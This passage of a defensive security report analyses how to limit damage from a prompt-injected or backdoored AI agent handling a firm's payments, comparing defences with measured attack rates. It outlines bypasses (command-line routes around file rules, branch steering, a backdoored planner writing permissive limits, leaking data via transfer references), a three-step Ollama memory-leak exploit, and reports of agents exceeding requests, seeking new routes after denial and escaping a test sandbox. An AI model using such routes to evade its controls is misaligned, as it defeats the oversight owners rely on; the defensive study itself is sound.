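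Ready-made filters are a weak substitute for the providers' own. Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on tasks and attacks chosen because the agents did badly on them. Without a defence, 58% of the attacks succeeded. Two open guard models, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, lowered this only to about 44%. These models were designed to check chat messages, and they don't detect instructions hidden in a configuration file. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in the material it reads lowered the rate to 14%. This warning is free to add, but it made one of the models, Gemma-3-12B, noticeably worse at its tasks. The researchers used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to the warning would probably succeed more often.

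Stricter defences have a different problem with small models. Several published designs ask the agent's own model to write a security policy or a plan, which ordinary software then enforces. Their developers tested them mainly on large remote models. Xu and colleagues ran four of them on their 15 local models, along with CapLite, a design of their own in which fixed rules set the policy:

| Defence | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
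|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% |

Every defence reduced the attacks but also made the agent much less able to do its work. With Progent, the small models wrote policies that let some attacks through and blocked many legitimate actions. CaMeL requires the model to write a program, and 68% of one model's programs would not run.

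CapLite allows an action such as a payment only if the user's own message states the recipient and the amount. If the owner of the bookkeeping firm asks the agent to pay this week's invoices, the account numbers appear only in the invoices, so CapLite would stop and ask the owner. That is safe, but the owner has to check every payment.

A provider that sees the same hidden instruction in requests from a thousand customers could recognise an attack in progress and block it for all of them, while the bookkeeping firm sees only its own mail. However, providers designed much of their monitoring to catch customers who misuse the model, not to spot a wrong account number on an invoice.

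### A model that stays the same

A local model doesn't change unless its owner changes it, whereas a provider can alter a remote model without notice or withdraw it. Nguyen and colleagues have incomplete results for Claude 3 Haiku because Anthropic retired it before they had measured how well it worked without an attack. They avoided this problem with the Llama models that Meta published in 2024 because they ran the weights themselves.

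A stable model also makes testing more worthwhile. Suppose the firm gives its agent *n* test invoices with injections in them, and the agent never obeys one. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate on such invoices is then below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. This result holds for a local model as long as the firm keeps the same weights, settings and harness, but for a remote model it holds only until the next update.

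The result applies only to invoices like those in the test. The experiments with adaptive attackers show that a model can pass a fixed test and still fail against someone who keeps trying. Published tests of the same weights, such as CAISI's testing of GLM-5.2, can help, though CAISI warned that the model might behave differently through a hosting company's API.

An injection that works on a pinned local model will also keep working until the owner replaces the model. Attacks replayed from the competition succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, and customers who moved to the newer model got this improvement without doing any training themselves.

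### Flaws in the server on the firm's own machine

Most local agents reach their model through a server program such as Ollama. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that it named Bleeding Llama. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity and probably affected more than 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1.

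The flaw was in the code that loads GGUF files. Older versions of Ollama trusted the positions and sizes in a file's tensor table without comparing them with the length of the file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains how an outsider could exploit this:

1. The outsider sends the server a GGUF file whose table claims more data than the file contains.
2. While compressing the model, the server reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in its memory into the new file.
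3. The outsider tells the server to upload the new file to a site that they control.

The copied memory could contain passwords and keys, the agent's standing instructions, and other users' conversations. For the bookkeeping firm, that could include the invoices the firm had chosen a local model to protect. Unlike the hidden programs described earlier, this attack relied on bytes missing from a GGUF file. It also didn't require the victim to download anything.

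The attack did require access to the server. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many people use a documented setting that opens it to the network. A firm might do this so that several office computers can share one model. If its firewall doesn't block outside connections, anyone on the internet can then reach the server. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* describes the 300,000 servers as internet-facing, so the figure counts servers an attacker could reach, not servers known to have leaked data.

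Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* adds that the standard version of Ollama doesn't require a password to create or upload a model. Fixing the memory leak doesn't change that. An outsider who can reach an open server might be able to save their own model under the name the agent requests, and would then control the agent's output. A firm that needs to share its server should therefore put a login in front of it.

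Other programs for running models have had similar flaws. In early 2024, researchers at Cisco Talos reported several memory errors in the code that llama.cpp used to read GGUF files. In November 2025, the security company Oligo described unsafe code that developers had copied between projects, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The code unpacked pickle data that arrived over the network, so anyone who could reach the right port could run a program on the machine.

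Remote providers also run software with flaws, but they have staff to fix it. A local user has to do this alone, and may have little time before an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 created working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Ollama's code is also public, so attackers could use its fixes in the same way.

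The firm therefore has good reason to keep its server up to date while leaving its model fixed. A new version of the server can change how the same weights behave, for example by handling the chat template differently, so the firm should repeat its tests after each update. It can run them before giving the new version access to the bank.

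## Which permissions are safe to give a model that may be compromised?

A permission is safe to give a model that may be compromised if the model's owner could undo or tolerate the worst possible use of it. For the bookkeeping firm, safe permissions probably include reading this week's invoices and preparing payments to known suppliers. They don't include paying an account that nobody has checked, however well the model did in tests.

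Ordinary security engineering works this way with any part of a system that nobody can certify. A shop can't prove that a new cashier is honest, so it limits the cash in the till and counts it every evening. Nobody can prove that a model is clean either, and as Syros and colleagues point out, only the agent's privileges limit the damage a backdoor can do. If the firm's agent can pay at most *m* dollars a day to unchecked accounts, and someone would notice a theft within *t* days, then:

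loss ≤ *m* × *t*

If the firm sets a limit of $2,000 a day and checks its bank statement weekly, it could lose up to $14,000 between checks. That maximum holds whatever the model does, as long as something other than the model enforces the limit.

### Controls that need the model's cooperation

Published attack success rates usually don't distinguish between malicious instructions the model refuses and those it obeys but the harness blocks. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates the two by recording the traffic between the agent and the model.

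A backdoored model doesn't refuse its own payload, so only the harness can stop the attack. Suppose 100 prompt injections reach an agent whose model isn't backdoored. The model refuses 90 and the harness blocks 2 of the other 10, so the attack success rate is 8%. With a backdoored model and the same harness blocking rate, 80 of 100 attacks would succeed. An instruction such as "never email an invoice to a stranger" gives no protection in that case, because only the model enforces it.

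There is little direct evidence about which permissions are safe to give a compromised model. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, found 660 claims that a particular safeguard helps against a particular attack, but researchers had tested only 278 of them. Most of the measurements below come from agents that made mistakes or obeyed a prompt injection. For backdoored models, the argument for each control depends mainly on who enforces it.

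### Least privilege and separate accounts

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task requires. The easiest way to limit an agent's access is to give it its own accounts instead of its owner's. The bookkeeping agent could have a computer account that can read one folder, a mailbox that receives only forwarded invoices, and a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them. The operating system, the mail provider and the bank enforce these limits, so they still work even if the model has a backdoor.

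A limit should block an effect however the agent tries to achieve it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the command line, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the usual tool could print it with a command. Filters on commands have a similar weakness, because an agent blocked from using the standard delete command can still delete the file with a short Python program.

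Uncompromised agents already find gaps in their permissions by accident. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. Agents also typically look for another route after a user denies a request. An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model can study a popular harness in advance and choose a route that the harness's filters miss.

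### Credentials outside the model's view

An agent that can read a password can also leak it. Anthropic describes two ways to avoid this in its own products. The harness can connect a resource, such as a code repository, before the agent starts, so the agent can use it without handling its access key. Alternatively, a vault outside the sandbox can hold the key, and a proxy adds it to the agent's requests as they leave. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions a Vercel firewall that adds keys to requests at the edge of the sandbox.

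If a proxy holds the key and keeps it out of the model's input, a backdoored model can't steal it, and neither can a dishonest router or an intruder at the provider. But a backdoored model can still use the proxy to do anything the key allows, just as it can click "confirm" in a banking session without having the password.

Short-lived credentials have a similar limit. A key that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a stolen log the next day, but the expiry doesn't stop a malicious tool call, which runs while the key is still valid.

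### Sandboxes and lists of allowed destinations

The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* uses operating system features to restrict file and network access for the agent and any script or program it starts. A backdoored model's commands face the same limits as an honest model's, unless they exploit a flaw in the sandbox. That exception matters more now that models can find such flaws, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their test environment in July.

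Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that sandboxes take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked software tests and builds. The harness then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect anything inside it. If the agent can write to the invoice folder from inside the sandbox, a backdoored model can empty that folder.

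A computer-use agent's most dangerous actions may happen outside the sandbox. Pluto Security analyzed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, and found that commands run in a well-isolated virtual machine. Programs there can't open network connections themselves, and a proxy outside the machine blocks any site not on an allowlist. But, as Anthropic discloses, the agent browses in the user's own copy of Chrome, outside the virtual machine, with the user's cookies and logins. If the bookkeeping agent pays bills through a logged-in browser, a sandbox around its command line doesn't restrict those payments.

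Lists of allowed destinations also let through more than they seem to. For sites such as GitHub, the Cowork proxy checks the site's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish the firm's own GitHub account from a thief's. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its designs after failures along network paths it had permitted. Permission to send email lets even more through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send mail, an injected instruction can get sensitive data out in a plausible message, and a backdoor could do the same.

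#### Why cutting off the network helps a local model most

An agent with a local model can have an empty list of allowed network destinations. A backdoored model can then read every invoice but can't send them anywhere itself. It can still write a wrong number, delete a file, or hide data in a document that somebody later sends out.

Even the shortest network allowlist for an agent that uses a remote model must include the address of the provider or router, which receives everything the agent reads. The allowlist therefore can't keep that data from an attacker at that address.

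A local agent loses much of this advantage when it has to browse or send mail. It can leak data to any site it can reach, through a search query or a web address as well as an attachment. Even a bank transfer can carry data. The reference field of a euro-area transfer holds 140 characters, so a one-cent payment to a stranger could reveal six suppliers' German account numbers.

The bookkeeping firm could keep most of the benefit by dividing the job between the agent and two ordinary programs. The first program saves invoices from the mailbox into a folder. The agent reads them offline and writes a list of payments. The second program, which holds the bank login, checks the list and submits it. The agent can no longer look up an unfamiliar supplier or answer a question by email, so someone at the firm has to do that. An agent whose whole job is web research can't work this way.

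### Actions that someone can undo

Of the file-misuse reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% described a permanent loss. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

YoloFS is a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but it can't make them permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

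If the model has a backdoor, the firm should not rely on the agent to correct itself, since the model that deleted the files would also decide whether to restore them. The separate storage area still works, because the file system keeps the originals whatever the model does. This safeguard depends on the user reading the list of changes before accepting them.

Nobody can undo a leak, and money sent to a thief is often gone within hours. A firm can make payments more reversible by having the bank hold them for a day, but it will then pay some suppliers late.

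### What approval prompts catch

A person who compares the account number on a payment with the supplier's record will catch a wrong number, whatever caused the error. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

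The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative, so people protecting their own money may do better than these results suggest. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, and a payment run of 50 steps would reach the point where hardly any of the testers were paying attention.

Anthropic's alternative, a classifier that reviews each call, blocked 89% of the same commands. It could help against a backdoored local model if the classifier is a different model. It is little use if an intruder controls the provider that runs both models, or if the review passes through the same malicious router as the call.

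The content of the approval prompt matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, an agent asks to send a report to the firm's auditor, who is an approved recipient. The user had said to send only totals, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the raw invoice rows into the report.

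| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, almost a quarter of the unsafe actions got through, so approval shouldn't be the only protection for a large payment.

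Hossain and colleagues take the facts in the better displays from a separate recorder, not from the agent's account of its actions. This is essential with a backdoored model, which could describe a theft as a routine payment. A bank's own phone app provides the same protection because it shows the account and amount the bank will use, and neither the model nor a router can change that screen.

Yan (2026) tested standing rules, a possible way to avoid approval fatigue, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* People without a software background chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money and deleting files. Their rate of stopping unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they then approved most of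 the agent's requests. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

Rules therefore help mainly when they settle in advance what the agent may do, while permission prompts are mainly useful if they are rare and concern something a person can check. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read plans. The bookkeeper would probably do better reviewing one weekly list of accounts and amounts than answering 50 prompts.

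### Separating the planner from untrusted content

Several defences against prompt injection divide the agent's work between two models. A *planner* sees the owner's request and decides what to do, but never sees untrusted content. A *reader* looks at emails and web pages and answers the planner's questions, but can't change the plan. In the notation of the previous section, where *s* is the standing instructions, *u* the owner's message and *d* the outside data:

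- *plan* = *P*(*s*, *u*)
- *value* = *R*(*d*)
- *action* = *plan*(*value*)

An instruction hidden in an invoice is part of *d*, so it can mislead the reader *R* but can't add a step to the plan.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Xu and colleagues tried on small local models. Its planner has to write the whole program before the agent looks at anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer use. Because the planner can't see the screen, its plans have to cover every screen that might appear, and they averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude agent had solved, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. In tests with another model, protection nearly doubled token use.

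An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. A fake cookie notice, for example, can get it to click on an advertisement. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88% of 74 such attacks succeeded against the CaMeL design, compared with 91% against an ordinary agent. In the paper's own system, COBRA, the planner also writes limits for each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may enter, and proxies check every outgoing request against them. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, and the agent kept 97% of its performance on tasks without an attack. COBRA doesn't count repeated operations, though, so a permitted payment could go out twice.

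*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a design that lets the planner see the screen but masks everything an outsider could have written. A masked value can reach the planner only if it matches a trusted source, such as the owner's message or the planner's own knowledge. No attack succeeded here either, but the drawbacks were greater. On 36 ordinary desktop tasks, the completion rate fell from 58% to 31% with one planner and to 39% with a stronger one. The stronger one used 7.5 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

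#### If the planner is compromised

These designs all assume an honest planner. Foerster and colleagues state explicitly that their attacker can't access or modify it. A backdoored planner could write the thief's account number into the plan. In COBRA, it could also write limits that permit the payment, and the proxies would enforce them. In the design by Seip and colleagues, it could confirm a false value from its own memory. This is a real concern because the most effective poison in the pretraining experiments taught the model a false "fact". A dishonest router could rewrite the plan on its way to the agent, even if the planner had no backdoor.

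The separation still makes some backdoors harder to trigger. The planner never reads the invoices, so a reference code on an invoice can't activate a backdoor in the planner. The attacker needs a trigger that reaches the planner another way, such as the date or a common phrase in the owner's request.

This suggests using the less trusted model as the reader. Foerster and colleagues propose a strong remote model as the planner and an open-weight local model as the reader, which also keeps the screen contents on the user's machine. Zingrillo and colleagues tested that combination, using GPT-5 as the planner and a 7-billion-parameter model as the reader. A backdoored reader could still report a false account number, but COBRA would reject it unless it came from the owner or a source that the plan authorises. However, the researchers tested readers that an attacker had misled, not backdoored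 readers, which might be more persistent.

If no model is trusted, a person has to write the rules. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the attacker and uses a logic solver to check each action against fixed rules. In one test, models tried to evade the rules on transfers, for example by splitting a large transfer into small ones. None succeeded, the checker blocked no legitimate transfers, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the checker and the rules are right. This approach suits bookkeeping much better than coding, because "pay only accounts on the supplier list" is easy to write as a rule, while nobody knows how to write one for "add no security holes to this program".

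### Three attacks on the bookkeeping agent

Suppose the firm chooses the following settings:

- The agent can read copies of this week's invoices and write to one other folder. It can't reach the originals or the backups.
- A separate program holds the bank login. It pays only accounts on a supplier list that the agent can't edit, up to a daily total. A person adds new suppliers after phoning them on a known number.
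- The agent can contact its model and nothing else. With a local model on the same machine, it has no network access.

The three arrangements differ most on data leaks. An intruder at the provider, or a dishonest router operator, can copy the invoices from the agent's requests. The harness can't block this because no tool call takes place. The firm can only limit the loss in advance, by giving the agent one week of invoices instead of ten years of records. A backdoored local model can't leak the invoices because it has no network connection to send them over.

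The payment program rejects any account number that isn't on the supplier list. It therefore blocks a thief's account number whether the intruder, the router or the backdoor put it into the payment list.

If the model's reply contains a command to wipe the invoice folder, the operating system blocks it because the agent's account can't write there. The agent could still delete its own unfinished work, and the firm would lose an afternoon.

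| | Direct API | API router | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data leak** | An intruder at the provider copies the request. No setting stops this; narrow read access limits the loss | The operator copies the request. No setting stops this; narrow read access limits the loss | The model tries to upload the invoices. Having no network access stops it |
| **Altered payment** | An intruder changes the account number. The supplier list stops it | The operator changes the account number. The supplier list stops it | A backdoor changes the account number. The supplier list stops it |
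| **Destructive command** | An intruder inserts it. Read-only access stops it | The operator inserts it. Read-only access stops it | A backdoor produces it. Read-only access stops it |

Even with these settings, the agent could pay the right supplier too much or pay an invoice twice, whether because of an attack or an ordinary mistake. The daily total limits the loss, and the payment program can reject repeated invoice numbers. Suppliers usually return overpayments, so this money is easier to recover than money sent to a thief.

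The local model's advantage in the top row also depends on the agent staying offline. If the owner later lets it answer suppliers' emails, restricting replies to addresses on the supplier list would stop it from sending the invoices to strangers, but it could still send one supplier another's prices. The owner could send each reply personally, but would have to open every attachment before sending.
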